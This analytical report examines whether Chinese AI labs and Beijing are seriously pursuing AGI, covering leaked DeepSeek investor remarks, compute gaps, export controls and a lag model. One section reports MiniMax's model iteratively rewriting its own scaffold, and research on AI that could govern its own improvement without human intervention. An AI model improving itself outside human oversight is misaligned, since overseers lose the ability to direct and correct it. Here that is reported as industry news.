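The fourth step is recursive self-improvement under another name. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？*, by the media account elsewhere (2026), collects 52 of Liang's remarks from several sources, with a warning that some of the wording may differ slightly from the original. In that version, Liang calls the singularity "gradual". He says he emphasizes continual learning because a person learns a job over time, whereas a user has to give a model all the context for each task. That is nearly impossible, he says, so AI can't yet replace an employee. He adds that DeepSeek builds its models first for its own researchers and only then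 for the public, because this is the fastest way to AGI.

Liang gave no dates. When an investor asked when continual learning might arrive, he answered that the whole world was studying the problem. He also thinks AI may eventually account for a tenth of the world's GDP, a modest forecast from someone who expects machines to do everything people can. He clearly wants AGI and has a route in mind, but he may not meet ChinaTalk's strict test for being "AGI-pilled", which requires expecting AGI within years.

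### Is the transcript genuine, and was it a sales pitch?

Feng (2026) notes in *Low profile, high AI ambition* that DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the transcript. When Bloomberg published *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), it had not verified the transcript and had received no immediate reply from the company. But 李 and 温 checked it with an unnamed institution that had invested in DeepSeek. The institution said that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were authentic.

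The press had also reported the main message before the leak. TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported on 22 May that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*, wrote in June that he had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors. So he almost certainly told investors that AGI came first, even if some sentences in the transcript are inexact. Fan and Li also report that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round, partly because the online reports of his comments had frustrated him. His frustration is consistent with a genuine leak, but he might have been just as frustrated by a forgery.

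He did have reasons to make the company's future sound grand. The first funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, and his fortune more than doubled afterwards, to $36 billion. Investors who want a share of AGI will fund a founder who promises to build it. He also reassured cautious investors that if the technology stopped advancing, selling access to DeepSeek's existing models could probably support a listed company.

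Other details are harder to explain as salesmanship. According to a Chinese report translated by Sinocism (2026), Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own money, about two-fifths of the round, while a state AI fund put in 1 billion. He told investors that full commercialization was very distant, and that anyone who had raised product lines with him in the past three years had wasted their time. He also said that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, and that doubling its prices would barely reduce demand. If so, a founder who mainly wanted income would probably charge more, although low prices also help DeepSeek commercially by stopping other companies from hosting its open models at a profit.

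DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. The Information reports that it decided to raise some because it was alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Liang blames China's lag on a shortage of computing power. Together, these suggest that he wanted the money so that DeepSeek could stay near the frontier.

### The other companies

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the next most credible claim. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang Peng says that AGI has been the company's goal since it was founded. He thinks it is achievable unless someone defines it in "some absurd way". One definition he mentions is AI that reaches the average human level across a range of abilities. This is much less demanding than Liang's definition, since the average person can't design a better language model.

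Zhang has given AGI interviews at convenient times, including one that Qian places just before Zhipu sold shares to the public. An internal letter from July 2026, after the company had listed, is more telling. According to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), the founder, Tang Jie, told employees that a new plan would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercialisation. Its four technical priorities are "fully self-training", long tasks, autonomous agents and safety. The founder of a listed company must expect a letter to all staff to reach shareholders, as this one soon did through the Chinese press. But he was also setting his own researchers' priorities, and doing that insincerely would have caused him some trouble.

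Moonshot is harder to judge because it has talked about AGI while raising money from early on. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, discussed AGI in an interview, translated by ChinaTalk as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, when the company was known mainly for its chatbot, Kimi. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot gives its goal as "AGI and globalization". The company also has a strong financial motive to sound ambitious. According to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026), investors' valuation of Moonshot rose from about $8 billion to $50 billion within roughly six months of 2026, as it prepared to list in Hong Kong. Its models grew from 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 to 2.8 trillion a year later, but a company that only wanted to sell the best coding assistant in China might have done the same.

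Qian writes that MiniMax's Chinese peers, by contrast, widely regard it as a commercial company with no AGI ambition. But its chief executive, Yan Junjie, has argued that AGI must be multimodal (able to handle images and sound as well as text), and MiniMax's technical work, described below, is more ambitious than this reputation suggests.

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, went further in public than any of these founders. At the company's cloud conference in September 2025, he called AGI inevitable and a step toward superintelligence. In the transcript, Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he describes three stages. AI first learns from what people have written. It then assists people by using tools, the stage he said it had reached at the time. Finally, it surpasses them by gathering raw data from the physical world and improving its own training systems and model designs.

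Much of the speech also promoted Alibaba's business. Wu predicted that the world would have only five or six giant AI clouds, and Alibaba sells cloud computing. He repeated a plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years, and the share price jumped. Introducing Afra's column in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, ChinaTalk editor Jordan Schneider said Wu seemed sincere, but that the market's response probably explained the company's new tone better than conviction did. Afra argues that Wu believes what he said. Afra also cautions against reading too much into Alibaba's earlier silence, because many founders were afraid to say anything grand in public after the state cancelled the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant in 2020 and punished other internet companies.

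There is less evidence about ByteDance and Tencent. Qian reports that ByteDance calls world models (systems that predict how their surroundings will change) one path to AGI, and that both companies have invested more heavily in them than their rivals have. Tencent's best-known AI researcher, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI. TMTPOST's *10 Key Reflections on China's Tech Giant Tencent's AI Second Half* summarises his view that AI has entered a "second half", in which finding the right problems is now harder than finding methods. A company with many products to improve would think this way. However, Tencent also invested 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek, which gives it a stake in AGI research whatever its own laboratories do.

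In January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* records that the speakers included Tang, Yang, Yao and the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. AGI is evidently an ordinary subject in the Chinese industry, but we can't tell from this how many of the people discussing it expect to build it.

### Why many Chinese scientists think AGI needs a body

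Qian quotes perhaps the simplest version of the theory, from Zhang Peng of Zhipu. First, engineers build a "brain" that handles language and images and has some grasp of the physical world. Then they give it hands and feet. The system predicts what will happen if it acts, then acts and compares the result with its prediction. The result becomes a training signal that changes the model, and the cycle repeats.

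The argument for this begins with the claim that a system that learns only from human summaries will have trouble going beyond human knowledge. Language models learn from what people have written, and Wu points out that most such knowledge of the physical world is second-hand. For example, a car maker planning next year's model relies on customer surveys and meetings. An AI that reads the surveys is limited to what customers thought to mention, but one with all the raw data from the cars might notice something nobody had.

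World models are meant to help with this. A world model predicts the next state of its surroundings, such as where a cup will be after a robot pushes it, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at the state-affiliated Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence predicted that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026. But a simulated cup moves realistically only if the simulation is accurate, and many Chinese researchers think no simulation can match the lessons of the real world.

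Several Chinese scientists consider embodiment important to machine intelligence. Zhang Bo, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, expects AI to pass through three kinds of interaction: language models with people, then agents with the virtual world, then robots with the physical world. He thinks most AI research wrongly treats thought as separable from a body and its environment. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, also considers embodied AI crucial for machines to understand the physical world, though he expects large models to remain the foundation. Zhu Songchun wants machines to learn emotions and values from people as well, which is why he places his simulated child among them.

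Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University thinks of AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. He briefed the Politburo at its study session on AI in April 2025. Three months later he told a major Chinese AI conference that an AI system should break a high-level goal into tasks, carry them out and use the results to refine its own behaviour. Qian considers his briefing the most direct sign that scientists' ideas about AGI are reaching the leadership. Xi did not mention AGI in his own remarks at the session, so it isn't clear how much of Zheng's idea reached the leadership.

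In the American view, the loop runs entirely inside the data centre, because models that are good at coding and research build their own successors. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described this cycle in January 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has set 2028 as the target for AI that builds its own next generation. A program can test many changes to a piece of code in the time a robot takes to make one bed, and can run thousands of tests at once if it has the chips. Someone also has to unmake the bed before the robot can try again. The Chinese loop, which depends on robots, would therefore be much slower, and people who expect AI to develop that way would see an intelligence explosion as less likely.

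Qian suggests that a scarcity of chips has helped shape the theory. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States but a deep supply chain for robots, which makes a route to AGI through robots attractive. That may explain why the theory is now popular with companies and officials, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI in the 1980s and Zhu's institute opened in 2020, two years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips.

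The theory is also not universally accepted in China. Liang's staircase has the same steps in a different order, with self-improving software first and robots last. In the remarks that elsewhere collected, he says that world models have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence and that multimodality is only a component. Qian, relying on earlier statements, had described DeepSeek as focused on multimodality. By May 2026, Liang, the founder of China's best-known AGI company, held a view much closer to Anthropic's than to Zhang Bo's.

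### The critics of large language models

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) collects statements from leading Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone can reach AGI. Zhu compares building bigger ones to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. Li Wu, a neuroscientist in Beijing, says that adding parameters won't produce true intelligence. Tang Jie's view is the most interesting because he builds language models himself. He believes that scaling "still has a long way to go", but also that human-level AI has to be embodied in the world.

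Some of the criticism is now out of date. Zhu complained that language models lacked mathematical reasoning, but by September 2025 Wu could point to gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The critics also disagree about what to build instead. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences works on networks that imitate the timing of signals in the brain, while others prefer robots or a mixture of approaches.

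Nearly all of these scientists object to the method of pursuing AGI rather than the goal, so their criticism doesn't show a lack of interest in it. Zhu calls general intelligence the "original intention and ultimate goal" of AI research. CSET reports that his institute, which has recruited some 30 leading scientists trained in America and Britain, avoids very large language models by choice. Measuring China's interest in AGI by the size of its training runs would therefore miss his work entirely.

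It is unclear how many Chinese researchers share this interest. Hannas and colleagues searched for papers from 2021 onwards that dealt with both AGI and language models. They reviewed 63 and picked out 24 as examples of work on the obstacles to AGI. Their review shows that such research exists, but because they searched only for papers on AGI, it can't show how common the interest is in a field that publishes many thousands of papers a year.

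### Self-improvement under other names

Qian found that MiniMax, like the Shanghai Innovation Institute with its "self-evolving closed loop", was working on recursive self-improvement without using the term. MiniMax announced in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of the new code added to its software, but didn't mention recursive self-improvement or the Chinese equivalent (递归自我改进).

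MiniMax became much more open in March, when it released a model called M2.7 and advertised its "self-evolution". MiniMax says an internal version improved a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and do programming tasks. The model studied its failed attempts, changed the code, ran tests, and kept or reversed the change. It did this more than 100 times without help and raised performance by 30 per cent. The company also said that the model did 30 to 50 per cent of the work in certain research and development settings, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* reports that MiniMax expects such self-evolution to move gradually towards full autonomy.

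These figures are less dramatic than they sound. MiniMax chose the settings in which its model did up to half the work. A better scaffold gets more out of an existing model but doesn't produce a new one. The Shanghai institute's tally of more than 100 new network designs doesn't show how many were worth using. At both laboratories, people still chose the goals and decided what to train next. But this is the same kind of work as the American companies' early steps, and it would lead in the same direction if it kept improving.

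Other Chinese developers were speaking more openly about recursive self-improvement by the spring. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports that Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI models, told officials and investors at a state-backed forum in March that "self-evolution" would be the most important trend in AI over the next twelve months, and that her team could already see a practical path to it. Chorzempa told Thompson that several laboratories discuss recursive self-improvement on their earnings calls. Thompson adds that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention. Qian's finding therefore describes 2025 better than late 2026. Chinese sources may call this work "self-evolution" (自进化) rather than use the literal translation of the American term, so it helps to search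 for both.

Qian argues that automating research is worthwhile for a laboratory whatever it believes about AGI. Self-improvement work is therefore rather weak evidence that Chinese laboratories want to build AGI, though it is good evidence of what they may become able to do.

### Do most companies only want customers?

Many people who know the Chinese AI industry well think its lack of interest in AGI is real. According to Qian, many AI governance researchers in China believe that DeepSeek, and perhaps now Zhipu, are the only labs there pursuing AGI. Afra, who spent five weeks among AI start-ups in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen in the summer of 2025, describes a "faith gap" in which people talk about AGI constantly but don't believe in it. The founders Afra met were mostly watching Silicon Valley for the next breakthrough to follow. Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously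 than most observers realise, but calls himself an outlier.

Liang also provides evidence for the doubters. In the remarks that elsewhere collected, he says that the whole industry fought over chatbot users in 2025 and over business customers in 2026, while DeepSeek cared about its AGI roadmap. He was flattering his own company, but he was also describing competitors he knows well to investors who could check his claims.

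A company can want both customers and AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions, and a coding agent is both a product and a tool for building the next model. Giving up revenue for research that may never make money is stronger evidence that a company wants AGI. DeepSeek appears to have done so for years, and Zhipu has told its staff that it will. The evidence for Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent consists mostly of statements that required no sacrifice and work that would have been profitable anyway. The doubters are probably right that the median Chinese AI company isn't serious about AGI, but they are wrong if they mean that nobody in the industry is. A country needs only one or two serious laboratories to compete in building AGI.

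Recent surveys are little help in establishing how many Chinese researchers expect AGI, or when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports on a 2023 survey of AI researchers worldwide whose median answer gave a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. The paper doesn't report the Chinese answers separately, and it warns that small changes in the question produce very different dates. In the first round, in 2016, respondents from Asia expected such AI much sooner than North Americans did, which suggests that Asian researchers didn't consider it a fantasy, but those answers are now ten years old.

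The closest thing for China itself is China Brief's *Survey*, which polled 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent thought the harms could be greater. About half agreed that AI would eventually be more intelligent than people, though the question didn't specify when. Many of China's AI researchers come from these two universities, but the students were not a sample of researchers, and they answered before DeepSeek became famous.

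## Is China behind by choice or by constraint?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are behind the best American laboratories mainly because they lack chips. They buy or rent what they can get, and Zhipu's next model is already delayed. Beijing's role is harder to classify, because Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying American chips that Washington was willing to sell. Whether China is behind by constraint or by choice depends on whether it would use more chips to close the gap or for other purposes.

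### How far behind is China?

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this roughly compares the two countries. The comparison is only rough because some American models are open-weight, and a Chinese company that kept its best model closed would drop out of the measurement.

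*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

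Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry measured it for Epoch at 6 to 7 months using GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a gap of 4 to 7 months for two other Chinese models in July. It put the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

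Liang Wenfeng gave the longest estimates when he met DeepSeek's investors in May 2026. *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of his remarks by the technology desk of the news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), has the fullest set of figures. He variously said China was 12 months, 12 to 18 months and 6 to 12 months behind, and then that "simply put" it was two years behind. The editors used 12 to 18 months in their summary.

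### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from which date is used to measure the lag. Raschka's lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but only 52 days behind on 23 October, when customers could first use it through Moonshot's own service (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model's position relative to Fable 5.1 was the same on both dates.

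The choice of test matters more. Artificial Analysis has a second index, meant for comparing new releases. On launch day Kimi scored 55 on it, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53. On the company's other index, Kimi had only matched Fable 5.1.

Public tests also understate the followers' lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. By Raschka's method, however, R1 was 130 days behind, while Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Whether China appears to be catching up or falling back therefore depends on which tests are used.

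A lab can also appear to have caught up when it has only matched an older frontier. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, scored models against the best result of their own era. DeepSeek V3 reached 94.1 in December 2024, almost level with the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But by then OpenAI had released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, and GPT-4o was no longer the frontier.

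Barry's figures on cybersecurity predate the public release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so they may already be out of date. A better Chinese model also wouldn't necessarily narrow the cybersecurity gap, because Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working attacks before releasing it (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That part of the lag is a choice, though it concerns only one dangerous skill.

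None of these tests covers American laboratories' unreleased models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached Kimi's score earlier in private. Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If a laboratory held a model back for six months, a measured lag of three months would mean a true lag of nine. The public gap can also shrink without any progress in China if American laboratories take longer to release their models.

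Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months may therefore be closer to the truth than Raschka's three months, at least for what laboratories can do rather than what they sell. Liang knows from his own work how much a benchmark score leaves out. But he also had a reason to stress the gap, since he blamed it on a lack of computing power and was asking investors for money to buy more.

### The shortage of chips

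The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a policy that has expanded "in fits and starts" since then. Until November 2026, the policy still allowed Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's chips to rent them in data centres abroad. For example, the *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor.

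A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipping chips, according to BIS (2026), the bureau of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also extended its licence requirements for chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it fears that buyers there will pass the chips on.

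A stock of 760 chips is very small for a laboratory. Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He also said China was working with one-twentieth of American compute.

It isn't clear what his figure of one-twentieth compares. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. One-twentieth is therefore too low for the two countries overall, but it could be right for a leading Chinese laboratory against a leading American one. Liang gives a reason why the gap between laboratories would be wider. In the account by 李 and 温, he complains that China has too many companies building large models, which spreads its resources thinly, whereas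 the United States has perhaps three. Some of DeepSeek's shortage therefore comes from how China distributes its chips rather than from American rules.

Liang said the shortage keeps Chinese models well below the size of the largest models, which he said activate about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the largest Chinese ones activate some tens of billions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a small part of the network for any one word. On the same training data, a model with ten times as many active parameters needs about ten times the compute.

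He estimated that training a model as large as the biggest ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting research. The GB300 is much faster than the H series, so this is far more than two and a half times the computing power DeepSeek had. He said that even the whole 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) DeepSeek was raising wouldn't be enough. So even if the United States lifted every export control, DeepSeek still couldn't afford to match the largest American training runs.

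Chinese chips fill only part of the gap. Liang said that Huawei's new 950 system could fully replace Nvidia's on price and performance, but added that it took four Huawei cards to do the work of one Nvidia card and that Huawei was two years behind. He expected to use Nvidia's chips for five years and Huawei's for three at most, because the older ones will waste too much electricity. Many engineers have considered software the main weakness of Chinese chips, but Liang thought everyone would see within a year that it worked. He thought the bottleneck was how many chips China could produce.

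He spoke most directly about choice and constraint when he discussed scaling, the practice of making models better by making them bigger. He said that DeepSeek wants to scale further but lacks the compute, so it works out how large a model its compute allows and trains that one. He told investors that China is too far behind to have reached the wall that people in Silicon Valley say scaling has hit.

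A founder raising money for chips would say this even if it were false, but the other laboratories are behaving as if they had the same problem. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said the new American rule could delay it into 2027. Moonshot fears that its major releases would come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas compute. These reports rely on anonymous sources, and a company that is late has an interest in blaming Washington. Still, a laboratory content with a small supply of chips would have no reason to rent so many abroad or to be alarmed at losing them.

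### Following as a strategy

China may be behind by choice because following costs less than leading. A fast follower lets a competitor pay for the first breakthrough and then copies it, avoiding the experiments that failed and knowing from the start that the breakthrough is possible. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, in safety too. He said they see the Americans working on the hard problems of alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and security, and expect to "piggyback on that work".

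This is a plausible business plan, but only for a laboratory that stays behind. American companies publish many of their alignment methods, and a developer that gives its weights away doesn't have to protect them from theft. A laboratory in the lead would have nobody to borrow methods from. If Chorzempa is right, Chinese laboratories either don't expect to lead soon or haven't thought about what they would do if they did.

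The best-known way to follow a leading developer is distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error or paying experts to write them. But it makes the follower dependent on the leader, because a model that only imitates another will usually not get far past it, and the supply of answers can stop at any time.

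Distillation suits a company that is happy in second place as well as one that has no alternative, so using it is weaker evidence of constraint than the response to losing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking the practice, which The Business Times' sources say is part of the reason GLM-5.5 is late. If distillation had merely been convenient, Zhipu could have spent more on compute and produced its own training data on schedule. Instead it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it perform like a model three or four times the size. Zhipu seems to have been making the best of limited resources. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* takes a similar view of the whole industry, which is losing access to American chips and models at the same time.

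The second part of the case is that Chinese companies have made cheap models a selling point. This isn't clear evidence that they prefer efficiency to scale, because cutting costs is partly a way to build bigger models. Liang told investors that the lower his costs, the larger the model he can train on the chips he has. Moonshot also copied the American strategy on a smaller budget with Kimi K3, which Interconnects describes as the product of a laboratory that scaled up its data, training tools and other known ingredients with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic or OpenAI. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* finds it surprising that the closed models' lead hasn't grown, given how much more compute their developers have. It treats the long-run gap as a question of economics more than ability, because laboratories need revenue to attract further investment.

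Liang also called "restraint" (克制) a strategy, but he meant limiting profit, not staying behind in AI. He believes that a company that tries to keep all the gains from AI for itself will fail, and he said that restraint raises DeepSeek's chances of achieving AGI. His low prices may mean he can buy slightly fewer chips. But he hoped for annual revenue of a few hundred million dollars, so even doubling it would bring in little compared with the $7 billion he was raising.

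The case that China is behind by choice is stronger for the state than for the companies. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that AI is "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most, but that they value it for what it does for other industries. In the United States, he says, people judge every new development by whether it brings AGI closer. A government that values AI for its use in other industries would spread its chips among factories, hospitals and many competing laboratories, much as China has done, and would accept that no single laboratory could match OpenAI.

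Shortages can also shape people's preferences. If Qian is right that scarce chips helped make the robot route to AGI attractive, its supporters will sincerely say that China has chosen a different path, even though the shortage influenced the choice. Giving them more chips would be one way to find out how much, because those who hold the theory for scientific reasons would keep building robots, while the others would start training larger language models. Liang already wants the chips, so the test is unnecessary in his case.

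### How long a lag should the shortage cause?

A simple calculation shows how far behind a laboratory should be if compute were all that mattered. Suppose an American laboratory reaches some level of ability today with an amount of compute C. Researchers keep finding better methods, so the compute needed for that same level falls by a factor g each year. After t years it is C/gᵗ. A Chinese laboratory with one-twentieth of the compute reaches the level when C/gᵗ = C/20, so that

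t = ln 20 / ln g.

If the requirement falls to a third each year (g = 3), the lag is 2.7 years. If it falls to a tenth (g = 10), the lag is 1.3 years.

Both answers are much longer than the measured gaps. The formula gives Raschka's 93 days only if g is more than 100,000, which is absurd, and Epoch's four months only if g is 8,000. Liang's figures fit far better. A lag of 12 months implies a g of 20, 18 months about 7, and two years about 4.5.

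One simplification makes the formula overstate China's lag. It assumes that the Chinese laboratory's compute stays the same while it waits for better methods, but the laboratory would keep buying chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the Chinese laboratory's compute grew at that rate, the condition would become (2.5g)ᵗ = 20, and the lag would be ln 20 / ln(2.5g). The table gives this lag in years for Liang's ratio of one-twentieth and for the national ratio of about one-seventh.

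| Chinese compute | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-twentieth, not growing | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| One-twentieth, growing 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| One-seventh, not growing | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| One-seventh, growing 2.5-fold a year | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Allowing for growth, one-twentieth of the compute implies a lag of about 11 to 18 months, which is very close to what Liang said. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody knows the growth rate g well and his estimates ranged from six months to two years. But his two claims are consistent with each other, since a laboratory with a twentieth of the compute could well be a year or more behind for that reason alone.

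Export controls that stopped a Chinese laboratory's compute from growing would, at g = 3, move it from the second row of the table to the first and nearly double its lag. Moonshot fears that its release interval would double, which is a similar increase but in a different quantity.

The public gap is three or four months, but even the most favourable cell in the table is about seven. Distillation and copying probably explain part of the difference. The formula assumes that both laboratories have the same methods at the same time and get no other help, but a follower that trains on the leader's answers skips part of the work. The measured gap is also smaller than the real one, because some tests overstate Chinese models' abilities and some American models have not been released.

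The ratio of one-twentieth may also be wrong for this purpose. It appears to cover all of a laboratory's compute, but American companies use a lot of theirs to serve customers and run experiments. The difference in the compute used to train a given model, which is what matters here, may be smaller. Kimi is also made by Moonshot, not DeepSeek, and Moonshot has been able to rent chips overseas. By the simple formula, a laboratory would lag by 93 days if it had three-quarters of the leader's compute at g = 3, or just over half at g = 10. No Chinese laboratory is likely to have that much, so compute can't be the only cause of the public gap.

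The remaining simplifications could push the answer either way. Methods don't improve at a steady rate, and some may work only above a certain scale, in which case a small laboratory would wait much longer than the formula implies. Talent also matters, but Liang sees almost no difference in it and attributes what difference exists to compute, because good researchers go where the chips are.

### What China did when it could buy chips

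Whenever chips became easier to get, Chinese companies sought more of them, and this is the best evidence on whether they are behind by choice. They rented chips abroad while the law allowed it. Most of DeepSeek's 20,000 equivalents had just arrived when Liang said he would buy as many more as he could at a reasonable price. He told investors that ideally he would spend all their money within six months, because it was better to turn it into Nvidia cards than to leave it in the bank.

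The Chinese government behaved differently. In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier American rules. Within weeks the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials were refusing to let the H200 in, and later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. Chan cited this slowness as evidence that Beijing isn't sprinting toward AGI.

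Officials had other reasons for caution. They want to protect Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which needs orders and experience to improve. Depending on American chips is also risky, because Washington could cut them off again, as it did with rented chips in November 2026. Liang seems to accept this reasoning. He said DeepSeek was buying Huawei's 950 mainly to help Huawei build up the software and users around its chips.

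The calculation above gives a rough idea of how far this caution sets a laboratory back. Halving a laboratory's compute adds ln 2 / ln g years to its lag if its compute isn't growing, which is about eight months at g = 3 and four months at g = 10. If its compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, the extra lag is about four months at g = 3 and less than three at g = 10. A government in no hurry for AGI could easily accept that delay, but it would be very hard to accept for one that expected AGI in two years and thought whoever got it first would dominate the world. Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is therefore good evidence that Beijing doesn't see AGI as so urgent, but it can't show that Beijing has no interest in AGI.

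The rule of November 2026 will provide another test. The 90 days for existing data centres end on 17 February 2027. If Moonshot and Zhipu lose their overseas compute and still release major models about every six months, they were less constrained than they said. If they slow down, Beijing can let in more Nvidia chips, where Washington will license them, or give the best laboratories priority for Huawei's chips. Either would suggest that it minds the delay. If it does neither and leaves Huawei's chips to whichever ministries, provinces and companies order them, the lag will be partly its own choice.

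A fall in the number of Chinese laboratories would be harder to interpret. Liang expects only three or four serious developers of large models to survive, because the others will find profits smaller than they hoped. Observers could therefore infer little about Beijing's intentions from a few bankruptcies and mergers, but a great deal from an order to hand the losers' chips to DeepSeek.

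## Could Beijing be hiding a race to AGI?

Beijing would have good reasons to hide a race to AGI. But a secret programme as large as those of the leading American laboratories is unlikely, because it would take chips and researchers away from Chinese companies, which would notice. A much smaller one is harder to rule out.

### Why a country that is behind might hide its interest

The argument for concealment is that announcing a race to AGI would give Washington a reason to restrict more exports. American officials restricted chip exports partly because they feared that China would reach AGI first, and China remains vulnerable to these restrictions until Huawei can make enough chips of its own. Until then, a cautious Chinese leader would sound uninterested in AGI. This would require little lying, because Beijing does want AI in factories and hospitals, and officials can talk about that without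 mentioning any plans for AGI.

The trade-off is easy to write down. Let C be the damage that tighter controls would do to a Chinese AGI programme. Let p be the probability of tighter controls if Beijing announces the programme, and q the probability if it keeps quiet. Silence then saves (p − q)C. It costs M, the help that Beijing loses because provinces, investors and universities don't know about the goal. Silence pays if

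(p − q)C > M.

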